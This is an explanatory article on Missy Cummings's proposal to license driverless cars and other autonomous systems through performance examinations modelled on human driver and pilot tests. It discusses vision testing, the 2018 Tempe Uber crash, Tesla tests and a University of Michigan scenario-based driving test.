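# Missy Cummings's proposal to license autonomous systems the way human drivers and pilots are licensed

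## What Cummings proposes and the gap it is meant to fill

Missy Cummings, an American engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, proposes that driverless cars and other autonomous systems should have to pass an examination before they operate in public, as human drivers and pilots do. The examiner would judge the machine by how it performs on agreed tests and would not have to trace how its software reaches each decision. Cars are her main example, but she also intends the idea for drones, medical technology and weapons.

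Cummings was a naval officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999. She flew the F/A-18 and was one of the Navy's first female fighter pilots. When she set out the proposal, she was a professor at Duke University, where she directed the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory. In 2021 she became a senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. She has since moved to George Mason University in Virginia, where she directs a centre for autonomy and robotics.

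Cummings's main statement of the proposal is the chapter "Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems" in *Safe, Autonomous and Intelligent Vehicles* (2019), edited by Yu, Li and colleagues. Certification is a formal finding by a regulator or an approved body that a system meets a stated standard. Cummings explained the argument more plainly in an interview that Martin (2018), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, published as *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?* She returned to it in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, where she cites the chapter on whether self-driving cars drive better than people, how unreliably they identify objects, and how to establish before deployment that a machine performs better than a human.

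### A driver nobody examines

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, according to NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. NHTSA writes and enforces safety standards for new vehicles and oversees recalls, while manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles comply. The states license human drivers, register vehicles, make traffic law and regulate insurance.

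This arrangement works as long as a person drives. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0, where the human does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no human under any conditions. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over on request. At level 4 it needs no human driver within its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker intends it to work. NHTSA tells the states that a licensed driver remains necessary up to level 3. Above that, the driver is software, which falls under federal regulation because it is part of the vehicle. But the Congressional Research Service points out in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* that the federal standards mostly presuppose a human driver. State examiners test only people, so neither the federal standards nor the state exams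 cover how well the software drives.

Officials know about this gap. Wisconsin DOT's public question-and-answer page, *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, says that who licenses the automation in a self-driving car is "undetermined currently". The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* reports that Congress could not agree how far to change the old division of labour "as the roles of driver and vehicle merge". According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, by the end of the Biden administration Congress had passed nothing specific to automated driving except minor funding provisions.

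Driverless cars are nonetheless legal and subject to some regulation. NHTSA can investigate defects and manage recalls, and most states that allow self-driving cars require a permit before testing starts. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government was drafting requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Virginia still had no specific law on testing or deploying them in November, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026), although a legislative work group had recommended a phased pilot programme under the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Cummings wants to add an examination of the autonomous system as a driver, which permits and recall powers do not provide. In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, London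 and Danks (2018) instead proposed staged approval like that used for drugs.

### What people have to pass

Most American driving tests have three parts. *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Sivak and Schoettle, 2015) lists them as visual performance, knowledge of the rules, and the physical skill of driving. The applicant reads an eye chart and answers questions indoors, then drives on a real road. Young drivers also go through graduated licensing. They start with a permit for supervised driving, move to a restricted licence that typically bans things like phone use or driving alone at night, and get full privileges only after a period without serious trouble.

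Commercial drivers face stricter physical standards. *Manufacturer self-certification of AVs?*, a column in the trucking journal CCJ, lists the federal rules for human truckers: 20/40 vision in each eye, the ability to tell the colours of traffic lights, and hearing good enough to catch a forced whisper at five feet. The columnist complains that a computer that cannot see the warning lights on a school bus faces no equivalent check.

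Pilots must meet more requirements than drivers. In the United States, a would-be private pilot ordinarily has to get a medical certificate, pass a written test and fly at least 40 hours, partly with an instructor, before taking a practical test with an examiner. In an interview for Marketplace's *The most dangerous stage in self-driving innovation* (2018), Cummings said that commercial pilots who work with advanced automation go through years of training, annual check rides and a flight examination to show that they can operate the aircraft "under conditions of uncertainty". She complained that nobody asks as much of people who buy cars with complicated driver-assistance modes, but she also called for vision tests that the cars themselves would have to pass before going on public roads.

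The pilot's licence may be a better model for Cummings's proposal than the driver's licence. American drivers usually take the road test once, and the state assumes that their skill lasts. Pilots are checked again periodically, which suits autonomous systems because their makers can replace the software overnight.

Aviation, however, has the same gap as road transport. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, explains that when naval officials clear an aircraft for flight, they certify that it is safe when flown by a qualified pilot. Qualifying the pilot is "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer decides to rely on that person's judgement if something goes wrong. An aircraft without a pilot does not meet the assumption behind the clearance.

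### From drivers' brains to software

Cummings uses the word "autonomous" narrowly. She defines an automated system as one that follows clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous data. An autonomous system takes in data about an unstructured world, turns them into information, generates alternatives and makes decisions under uncertainty. Many machines fall somewhere between. Her example in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine is the Global Hawk, a highly automated Air Force drone that shows a low level of autonomy only when it loses the link to its operators and has to land itself at an emergency airfield. The distinction matters because engineers can check an automated system against its rules, but they have no complete list of right answers for a machine that decides under uncertainty.

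Cummings bases her argument on how people are licensed. Licensing authorities certify a driver on performance in an agreed set of tests, she told Martin; they "don't certify drivers' brains cell by cell." An examiner can license a driver without knowing how neurons produce a safe left turn.

The software she considers next learns from examples and uses probabilistic reasoning, often through black-box algorithms such as convolutional neural networks, which most driverless cars have used to interpret camera images. Engineers cannot predict with much assurance how such a network will behave, especially in conditions nobody foresaw. A network that recognises an upright school bus may fail to recognise the same bus lying on its side. So reading the code will not show whether the car is safe, just as a brain scan would not show whether a teenager is a safe driver.

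Cummings concludes that regulators should test outcomes. A test based only on behaviour would also still work when programming methods change, and she wants one "flexible enough to adapt to new coding approaches". She would accept a reliable 10% improvement on human drivers as a starting point, with manufacturers, regulators and academics setting the threshold together. The tests would be strict while the technology is new and could be relaxed as its known weaknesses are resolved. She left open whether a car should retake the test after each software update.

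This argument has a problem, because if nobody can predict how a network will behave in unfamiliar conditions, neither inspecting it nor watching it drive well for an hour will help much. A short road test is informative about a person because people are alike in many ways that the examiner never has to check. Someone who brakes for an upright bus will brake for an overturned one, but we can't infer the same about a network. The analogy therefore supports judging machines by performance, but it doesn't support giving them tests with the same length or content as the ones people now take.

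Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a related objection in *A Driver Test for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Getting a licence requires passing the test and also "being 16". The age limit is a rough stand-in for maturity, which no driving test measures. For Koopman, maturity includes noticing that something is wrong, bringing the car to a safe state, improvising when something weird happens, and making allowances for other drivers who are having a bad day. He thought automated systems were especially poor at detecting when they cannot interpret a situation.

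This rules out giving a machine the existing human test unchanged, but not an adapted test, provided the adaptation goes far enough. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher et al., 2020) describes one way to adapt it. The certifier starts with what the human licence assesses, adds the abilities it takes for granted in people, such as maturity and life experience, and considers any interface, such as a cockpit, that the machine will take over from a human operator. Even abilities that the human test covers may need a different kind of check in software. Sivak and Schoettle give an example of abilities the licence takes for granted. No American state tests whether applicants can recognise a downed power line or a flooded road, presumably because everyone can, but computers had trouble with both in 2015.

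### Two earlier versions of the idea

Sivak and Schoettle, at the University of Michigan, suggested licensing the machine before Cummings did. In October 2015 they argued that self-driving vehicles should have to take a test, and gave six reasons. First, sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, so performance will differ too, as it does between people. Second, the cars' sensors worked poorly in bad weather. Third, the cars were weak at recognising visual patterns. Fourth, nobody had tested them thoroughly in demanding conditions such as snow. Fifth, some drifted over the centre line on curves even on clear days. Sixth, they would sometimes have to choose between two harmful outcomes.

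Four of these reasons describe the prototypes of 2015 and become weaker as the cars improve. The point about variation between manufacturers has held up best. As long as companies build their systems differently, one company's good record is weak evidence about another's system, which is also the usual reason for examining people individually.

Sivak and Schoettle gave a mixed answer on graduated licensing for self-driving cars. Months of daylight driving help prepare a teenager to drive at night, because handling the car takes less and less conscious attention. Sivak and Schoettle argued that a self-driving car gains nothing comparable, because daylight driving cannot supply any hardware or software it lacks for driving at night. They still saw a use for restricted licences. A manufacturer confident in its car in all conditions except night and snow could have it tested for the remaining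 conditions and receive a provisional licence that excludes those two. It could then apply for a full licence once an updated car passes an unrestricted test.

Their either-or fits sensors better than it fits learned software, where data from one setting may well improve performance in another. It also doesn't address Cummings's own use of the comparison. When she told Martin that her scheme was "almost like graduated licensing", she was thinking of what the public learns about the car. People come to trust the system because they have seen how it operates, whether or not it has improved.

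The second forerunner came from defence research. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, wrote *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* for the Air Force Research Laboratory. They judged conventional testing inadequate for machines that adapt, because there are too many possible situations to test and a machine's response to the same input can change after it enters service. They proposed licences modelled on the driver's licence. A licence permits certain activities in certain environments (a car licence does not cover buses) and reflects enough assurance for that purpose, but not proof.

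Their example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own routes and has trouble with wind. It might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground, then for either stronger winds or terrain with obstacles but not both, and only later for general use. Each licence would rest on what they call a dependability case: an explicit claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting them. To judge behaviour in tests, they want "normative oracles", independent standards of good conduct that work like an answer key, a grader and a score. An oracle only has to identify getting stuck as a bad result, not determine the best path through rough country.

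Tate and colleagues also addressed how to relicense a system that learns or receives an upgrade, which Cummings had left open. They would require the system to requalify through tests at set intervals or whenever monitoring shows its decisions drifting from the standard. If its competence has narrowed, the operator may be able to reset it to its original state.

Tate and colleagues differ from Cummings in how they treat the inside of the machine. Besides test results, their evidence includes mathematical proofs about parts of the design, the developer's track record and the system's service history. The comparison with a teenager's brain is a little misleading here, because engineers can choose an architecture that is easy to check, and Tate and colleagues want them to do so from the start. Cummings's argument does not exclude such evidence, but it gives regulators no particular reason to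 ask for it.

More recently, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, offer another justification for the idea. They suggest that familiar routines like driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. Evidence that the exams build trust would not show that they detect unsafe machines, because an easy test could reassure people just as well.

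### Drones, medicine and weapons

Cummings told Martin that drones and "even medical technology" need a new regulatory framework as much as cars do. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, she adds surgical robots and weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners for a ban on offensive weapons of this kind say their use should always remain under "meaningful human control". Cummings would replace that demand with "meaningful human certification".

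Cummings objects first that nobody agrees on what human control means. It might mean that a person launches the weapon, possibly from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can abort the strike. She also objects that people in control make terrible mistakes. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard; one investigation found 130 human errors behind the shootdown. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates.

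She would require commanders to certify in advance that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and the weapon's designers to certify, by rigorous testing, that it can identify and engage such a target better than a person could. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, using a form of scene matching that involves no machine learning. Weapons that rely on learned vision to pick out moving targets do not meet it, and she did not expect them to soon. Until they do, she wants humans to keep identifying those targets. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

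Cummings and the campaigners disagree less than their two slogans suggest. She calls the advance choice of targets the most meaningful form of human control, so part of the dispute is about when the human decides. The test itself is a larger problem. A driving test can draw on a century of experience with roads and on an existing test for humans, but war, by her account, consists of situations the system has never encountered, and an enemy has every reason to create more of them. She concedes that this kind of certification is still unsolved for both military and civilian systems. Weapons aimed at moving targets must therefore be "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances", a higher standard than the 10% she would accept from a car.

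## Testing what the machine sees

Cummings would begin the licensing exam with a vision test. Two days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, she said on television that driverless cars need vision tests because "we certify and license humans by checking their vision", according to CNBC's *Driverless cars aren't safe or ready for the road*.

The eye tests that people take would be useless for testing what a driverless car sees. A British learner only has to read a number plate at a set distance. The University of Oxford's *Autonomous Vehicles* expresses the hope that there would be an outcry if anyone tested a driverless car that way. The test is good enough for people because someone who can read the plate can also tell a cyclist from a signpost. A machine can easily capture sharp images, but its software may not recognize what is in them. In IEEE Technology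 and Society Magazine, Cummings calls computer vision and machine learning the "Achilles' heel" of all autonomous systems. She later told the podcast The Deep View that most of the problems in self-driving cars arise in perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings.

### From sensor data to a predicted path

Cameras record light, while radar and lidar measure distance by timing the echoes of radio waves and laser pulses. Low sun can saturate a camera's pixels. *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022), a study of advanced driver assistance systems, cites earlier work in which glare led to false detection rates of up to 16%.

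The software then has to detect objects by separating them from the background. It can miss a person or report one who isn't there. Next it classifies each object into a category such as pedestrian, vehicle or bicycle. It learns these labels from huge collections of example pictures, and Cummings told The Deep View she was certain that every such collection is incomplete. Her example was a man an acquaintance had seen juggling in the middle of a San Francisco intersection.

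Sensor fusion combines data from the cameras, radar and lidar into one picture. When the sensors disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing between them, and that rule can discard the better reading. Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so that the system can treat them as one moving object and calculate its speed. If the link breaks, the object seems to have just appeared. Finally, the system predicts where each object will go, and earlier mistakes carry over into the prediction. If the software has labelled a pedestrian as a parked car, it will not predict that she will step into the road.

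### The Tempe crash

The Uber car was a modified Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, it hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The operator who should have been supervising was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman.

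| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object (from lidar, as are all later labels) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
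| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The car's sensing and detection worked, and its radar picked up the woman from more than 100 metres away. But the software discarded an object's tracking history every time its label changed, so it kept treating her as a new object. It predicted no movement for unknown objects. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

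By the time the software determined that she was in the car's path, the car could not avoid her without exceeding Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). The software then waited one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent violent braking at false alarms. After that it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving. The NTSB describes a Volvo simulation in which that system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash and found that it identified the woman as a pedestrian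 at about 88 metres.

Cummings had blamed gaps in computer vision and sensor fusion before the investigation's findings were public, and those findings largely support her. But the car might well have passed a simple vision test that checked only whether it could detect a person at 100 metres. To catch the fault, an examiner would have to follow an object for several seconds and check that the car's label, speed estimate and predicted path for it stayed sensible. Even that test would not have exposed the one-second delay, which was in the car's decision-making.

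### Altered signs and strange poses

Less than three weeks after the crash, Cummings warned congressional staff about "passive hacking", according to Duke Today's *Technological, Regulatory Innovation Needed to Ensure Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Research*. In passive hacking, an attacker changes the car's surroundings rather than the car itself, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that the software reads it as a speed limit sign.

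In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used black and white stickers to make a neural network misread a real stop sign. They calculated a sticker pattern that would work from different distances and angles. The network misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car.

That network was a classifier, which only labels a picture. A car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in a street scene. A reply published within months reported the finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), also reports that such signs were not yet dangerous to detectors, which are more common in autonomous vehicles than classifiers. Cummings did tell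 Martin that the threat was emerging "in research settings". Her example is a good reason to include altered signs in a vision test, but it is weak evidence that cars on the road would have failed such a test.

Her other example, the school bus lying on its side, involves no attacker. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, such as a school bus and a fire engine, at many different angles and asked an image classifier to name them. For objects that the classifier recognised easily in their normal position, it was wrong for 97% of possible poses. About three quarters of the poses that fooled it also fooled a standard detector, so the answer to the stop-sign study doesn't apply here. The results support her point about the overturned bus, but the 97% is not an error rate for traffic, because buses on the road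 are rarely in such poses.

### Cummings's tests of cars on sale

For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (2020), Bauchwitz and Cummings rented three 2018 Teslas through a car-sharing service and tested them on a highway and a closed track in North Carolina. These cars need an attentive driver, so the tests covered warnings as well as vision.

In one track test, the cars approached mock roadworks with a painted lane shift and a barrier of seven cones. Two of the three cars avoided the cones in all ten runs. The third headed for the cones in all ten and warned the driver in only three. In another test, the driver nudged each car towards the edge of the road with emergency lane-keeping switched on. In half the runs, the car neither warned him nor steered back. The cars did much better on sharp curves without lane markings, where all three held the road in all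 30 runs and came to a safe stop when the driver ignored their warnings. But the first warning came between 43 and 1,255 feet after the curve began.

The three cars ran different software versions, and the erratic one also had a different processor and had received an update the evening before testing began. The study therefore can't separate the effect of software from differences between individual cars. *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (2025) is better designed for that, with 148 collision-warning and emergency-braking tests on five cars over four calendar years.

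Cummings's work on Tesla also drew a complaint about her business interests. CleanTechnica's *A Funny Thing About That IEEE Report On Tesla's Autopilot System* (2021) pointed out that she was a director of Veoneer, a supplier of car-safety electronics, and that her Duke profile did not list the post. This is a good reason for others to repeat the tests, but it doesn't explain why a car drove at a row of cones ten times.

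In 2022, Cummings and colleagues reported tests of six cars, three each of two models that they did not name. An inflatable human figure, six feet tall and dressed in a shirt and jeans, crossed the track in bright sunshine as each car approached at 40 mph. One model gave no sign of detecting the figure in 120 runs. The other displayed a pedestrian icon in 122 of 123 runs but braked in only 103, and in three it accelerated. One of the three cars of the second model typically displayed the icon about 100 feet later than the other two.

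Sivak and Schoettle wanted each new model, but not every car, to pass a test, according to CIO's *will self driving cars pass road tests*. That is sensible, since nobody could examine every vehicle that leaves a factory. But if cars of one model can differ this much, the examiner should test several of them, including some that have been on the road for a while.

### How far away, and how often

An examiner would need to decide at what distance a car must recognise a pedestrian. The following calculation is illustrative and not Cummings's own. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres every second, so it travels 10 metres during a half-second reaction time. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about another 29 metres (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). The car therefore has to recognise the pedestrian at least 39 metres away. Uber's one-second delay would add another 20 metres.

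At 40 mph the same calculation gives about 32 metres. In the runs with clear lane markings, the car that was slowest to display its icon in the pedestrian test did so at an average of 104 feet, also about 32 metres. That left it no margin on average, while the other two cars of the same model had nearly 30 metres to spare.

The examiner also has to decide how many successful trials are enough. If a car misses pedestrians at a rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a miss, the examiner can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a miss, and more if the car misses even once.

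These numbers apply only to the conditions of the trials. Three hundred runs past the same dummy at noon are little evidence that a car would detect a child in a dark coat at dusk, so each combination of light, weather and clothing needs its own trials. No test track could handle that many, and the examiner would have to use recorded sensor data or simulation for most of them. But a simulation can't test how well a car sees if it assumes that the sensors work ideally, as Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash did.

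It takes far fewer trials to fail a car than to pass one. A result of 120 misses in 120 trials is clear without statistics. Koopman argued in *A Driver Test for Self-Driving Cars* that an acceptance test can at most prove a system unsafe, and that for life-critical software the rigour of the engineering process also matters. He is right about a short test, but a long series of trials without a miss puts an upper limit on the miss rate. That limit applies only to the situations the examiner included.

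### Is a separate vision test necessary?

A separate vision test can reveal failures that an examiner could miss by testing only the whole car in traffic scenarios. A car that always stops for pedestrians is safe whatever it calls them, but a scenario can end without a collision even if the car never detects the pedestrian. In the pedestrian test, Cummings and colleagues timed the inflatable figure to just clear the car's path even if the car didn't brake, and no car hit it. An examiner who counted only collisions would have passed the model that never detected anything.

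A vision test poses a difficulty for Cummings because it requires some access to the inside of the machine. A person at an eye test reads the letters aloud, and a car would have to provide something equivalent, such as a record of what it detected, where and when. Requiring this record goes a little beyond her principle of judging a system by its performance, although it is much less than inspecting the code. Some newer driving systems use a single network to turn camera images into steering and braking, and they may not produce a list of objects that an examiner could check. In that case, the examiner could only infer what the car had recognised from how it behaved.

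Grading a system on how well it judges position, speed and timing would be more useful than grading it on whether it labels objects correctly. The Uber car needed to detect that something was moving into its lane, even if it couldn't identify a woman with a bicycle.

Developers who know the scenes in a fixed test could also add them to the training data until the network passes, without making it any better elsewhere. Examiners could counter this by keeping the scenes secret and using new ones each time, but this only helps with hazards that somebody has thought of. On The Deep View, Cummings said that engineers can deal with jugglers once they know about them, but that nobody knows how to fix the trouble computer vision has with rotating lights on police cars and fire engines. She suggests that a car should recognise that an emergency vehicle is nearby, pull over and wait until it has gone.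 An examiner could test for this caution even where no one can make recognition reliable.

### Cameras alone

Cummings calls vision-only self-driving "a non-starter" in *Are We There Yet*, a set of slides on the hazards of self-driving. Tesla disagrees, and began removing radar from its cars in 2021. The case for cameras is that people drive by sight and that road signs, signals and painted lines suit drivers who do. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car, and a system with one kind of sensor never has to reconcile conflicting readings from two. The Tempe crash lends some support to that last point. Uber's radar had estimated the woman's speed, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known velocity.

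The same crash also supports the other side's argument. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, when the car was some 38 metres away, roughly its stopping distance at that speed. The radar had detected her more than three seconds before that. NTSB investigators thought that a person at the scene could have seen considerably more than the dashboard camera recorded, so a better camera might have done better too. Still, radar and lidar don't depend on street lighting, and they give a car another way to detect an object. They help less with identifying it, which still depends mostly on learned software.

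Federal investigators have looked into the weakness in perception that worries Cummings. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that still requires supervision, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation after reports that cars using the system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect, and running a red light can result from a failure of perception or judgement.

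An examiner could test camera-only cars without first settling the dispute. These cars could be held to the same required distances and miss rates as other cars, including at night and when driving toward a low sun. Cummings's principle is to test outcomes, so a camera-only car that met the standard should pass. Her term "non-starter" is therefore best read as a prediction that none will.

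## Testing knowledge of the rules, driving and judgement

After the eye test, a learner driver takes a written test on traffic law and then a road test with an examiner. The written test would be useless for a machine, because software can store and reproduce the whole traffic code whether or not the car will give way at a junction. Fisher and colleagues explain in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a written exam works for people because their memory is limited and they have to reason about the subject to answer.

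Fisher and colleagues would replace the written questions with scenarios in which a machine behaves properly only if it applies the relevant rule. They also suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software always has some property, such as never entering a junction on a red light. A proof establishes more than a scenario can, because it covers every case in the model of the software. But it requires access to the machine's internal workings, and Cummings wants regulators to be able to do without that access. Her approach would therefore merge the written test and the road test into one practical examination.

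An examiner who sees only a car's behaviour may not know why it broke a rule. A car may exceed the speed limit because its map has the wrong limit, or because speeding up briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues think a certifier sometimes needs to know which. The examiner can find out by removing the danger and seeing whether the car still speeds. Whether a car should speed to avoid a crash also depends on the country. When Fisher and colleagues wrote, German law did not allow drivers to exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations.

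### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Cummings's framework for sorting tasks by how hard they are to automate also helps show which parts of an examination are hard to set. It starts from the engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), Cummings added expertise as a fourth kind and plotted all four against uncertainty. She presented the framework again in *Informing Autonomous System Design Through the Lens of Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-Based Behaviors* (2018). The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the record of a workshop session on drones, includes a version of the diagram adapted from her licensing paper.

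Cummings takes her examples from flying. Keeping an aircraft on its heading, height and speed is a skill: the pilot compares the aircraft's state with the intended one and corrects the difference. Autopilots do this better than people, who struggle to concentrate for more than 20 or 30 minutes and take about half a second to react. When an engine warning light comes on, the pilot follows a rule by looking up the procedure. Recognising the right procedure is difficult because one alarm can signal several different failures. Pilots need knowledge when the rules do not settle what to do. In 2009 the captain of an airliner that had lost its engines had to choose between the Hudson River and a nearby airport, and he chose the river. Expertise comes from using knowledge in very different conditions. Cummings considers a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours less of an expert than one who has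 handled many failures in the same time.

In 2014 Cummings wrote that knowledge-based reasoning and expertise were "for now" beyond computers. Driverless taxis have since handled a lot of unscripted traffic, so that assessment is dated, but the framework is still useful to an examiner. The examiner can test a skill by measuring how far the car strays from its lane, and a rule by checking the car's behavior against the law. Knowledge is harder to test because competent drivers may disagree about the right answer. Expertise is harder still, because it shows only in situations the candidate has not met before, and a test situation soon stops being new once it is published.

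According to Duke Today, Cummings told congressional staff in April 2018 that human drivers will cross a double yellow line to leave plenty of room for a cyclist, but "a rules-based car would not come out of the lines." Such a car may also fail to expect the same flexibility from others, such as a lorry driver who swings wide before a right turn.

An examiner could test judgement by putting a cyclist on a narrow road and varying the oncoming traffic and the view ahead. The car should cross into the other lane when it is visibly clear and otherwise wait behind the cyclist. But developers who know about the exercise can program "cross if clear" as one more rule. That would be good for cyclists, but a pass would then be evidence that the car can handle this one exception, and little evidence of how it would handle others.

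### The Michigan driving test

The most developed working version of a driving test for machines comes from Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part assessment. Like Cummings, the group treats the car as a black box and judges only what it does.

The first part, the Driver Licensing Test, has 14 scenarios, which Liu and colleagues picked from an existing library. The scenarios include a car cutting in, an oncoming car drifting across the centre line, a pedestrian stepping out away from a crosswalk, and a roundabout. Together they cover 71.5% of the crash types seen in urban driving. Liu and colleagues do not consider the set complete and designed the method so that others can add to it.

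The researchers described each scenario with a set of numbers. For a cut-in, they needed only the gap between the cars when the other driver starts to change lanes and the difference in their speeds. They extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset to see which combinations of gap and speed difference occur. For each combination they calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared that with how hard human drivers braked in real cut-ins.

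| Risk level | Braking required, compared with human drivers | In the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | among the gentlest 20% | no |
| Low | between the gentlest 20% and the hardest 10% | yes |
| Mid | among the hardest 10%, but not the hardest 1% | yes |
| High | among the hardest 1% | yes |
| Infeasible | harder than any human braking observed | no |

This grading gives examiners a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on their opinion. But it reflects what drivers usually do, and most cut-ins need only light braking, so an alert person may still be able to handle a "high-risk" case.

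The researchers then divide the range of possible gaps and speeds into cells, with smaller cells where the risk is high, and use the middle of each cell as a test case. The cut-in scenario has 46 cases, and the whole test has 723. The car attempts each case three times because the software and the test equipment vary a little from run to run. It fails a case if it collides in any run, and it fails the whole test if it fails any scenario.

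Three runs of a single case provide little evidence, because a car that crashes in a quarter of its attempts at that case has a 42% chance of getting through all three without a crash. A whole scenario provides more, since its fifty cases make 150 runs. If the car completes them all without a crash, the 3/*n* calculation puts its average crash rate below about 2%, in situations that are deliberately harder than ordinary traffic.

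Liu and colleagues tried the test in simulation on Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that may not match commercial systems. The software passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk but failed 26 of 33 with a pedestrian elsewhere, a weakness similar to that of Uber's software, which had no provision for people crossing outside crosswalks. One of those failures was a low-risk case in which the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, but the car braked too late and too gently. The software also failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane.

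Poor vision did not cause these failures, because the researchers bypassed the software's perception and gave it the exact position of everything around it. A system can therefore pass a vision test perfectly and still hit a pedestrian, which is a good reason to test driving separately. On a real track, where the car had to rely on its own sensors, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving passed all ten test cases, five with a dummy car and five with a dummy child. Ten cases at about 20 mph were enough to demonstrate the procedure but not to judge how well the Tesla drives.

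In the second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps of a simulated town rather than working through a fixed list of scenarios. It shares the road with simulated human drivers, whose crash rate the researchers matched to Michigan's records. Crashes are so rare that ordinary simulated traffic would take far too long to produce enough of them. The simulator therefore picks the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes it do something dangerous more often than a real driver would. To correct for this, the simulator weights each run by *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the probability of that sequence of events in normal traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered traffic. If the simulator makes a swerve a thousand times more likely, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

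Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware.Universe crashed at an estimated rate of once every 330 miles, about a thousand times as often as a human driver. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario to test. At one roundabout, the car got stuck after replanning its route around a vehicle that had edged in. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. At a junction, the car stopped on a green light because it predicted that a driver facing a red would keep going. It also crashed repeatedly because it kept going when it had right of way over aggressive drivers and reacted only once they were in its path. Like Cummings's car behind the cyclist, it followed the rule when a sensible driver would have given way.

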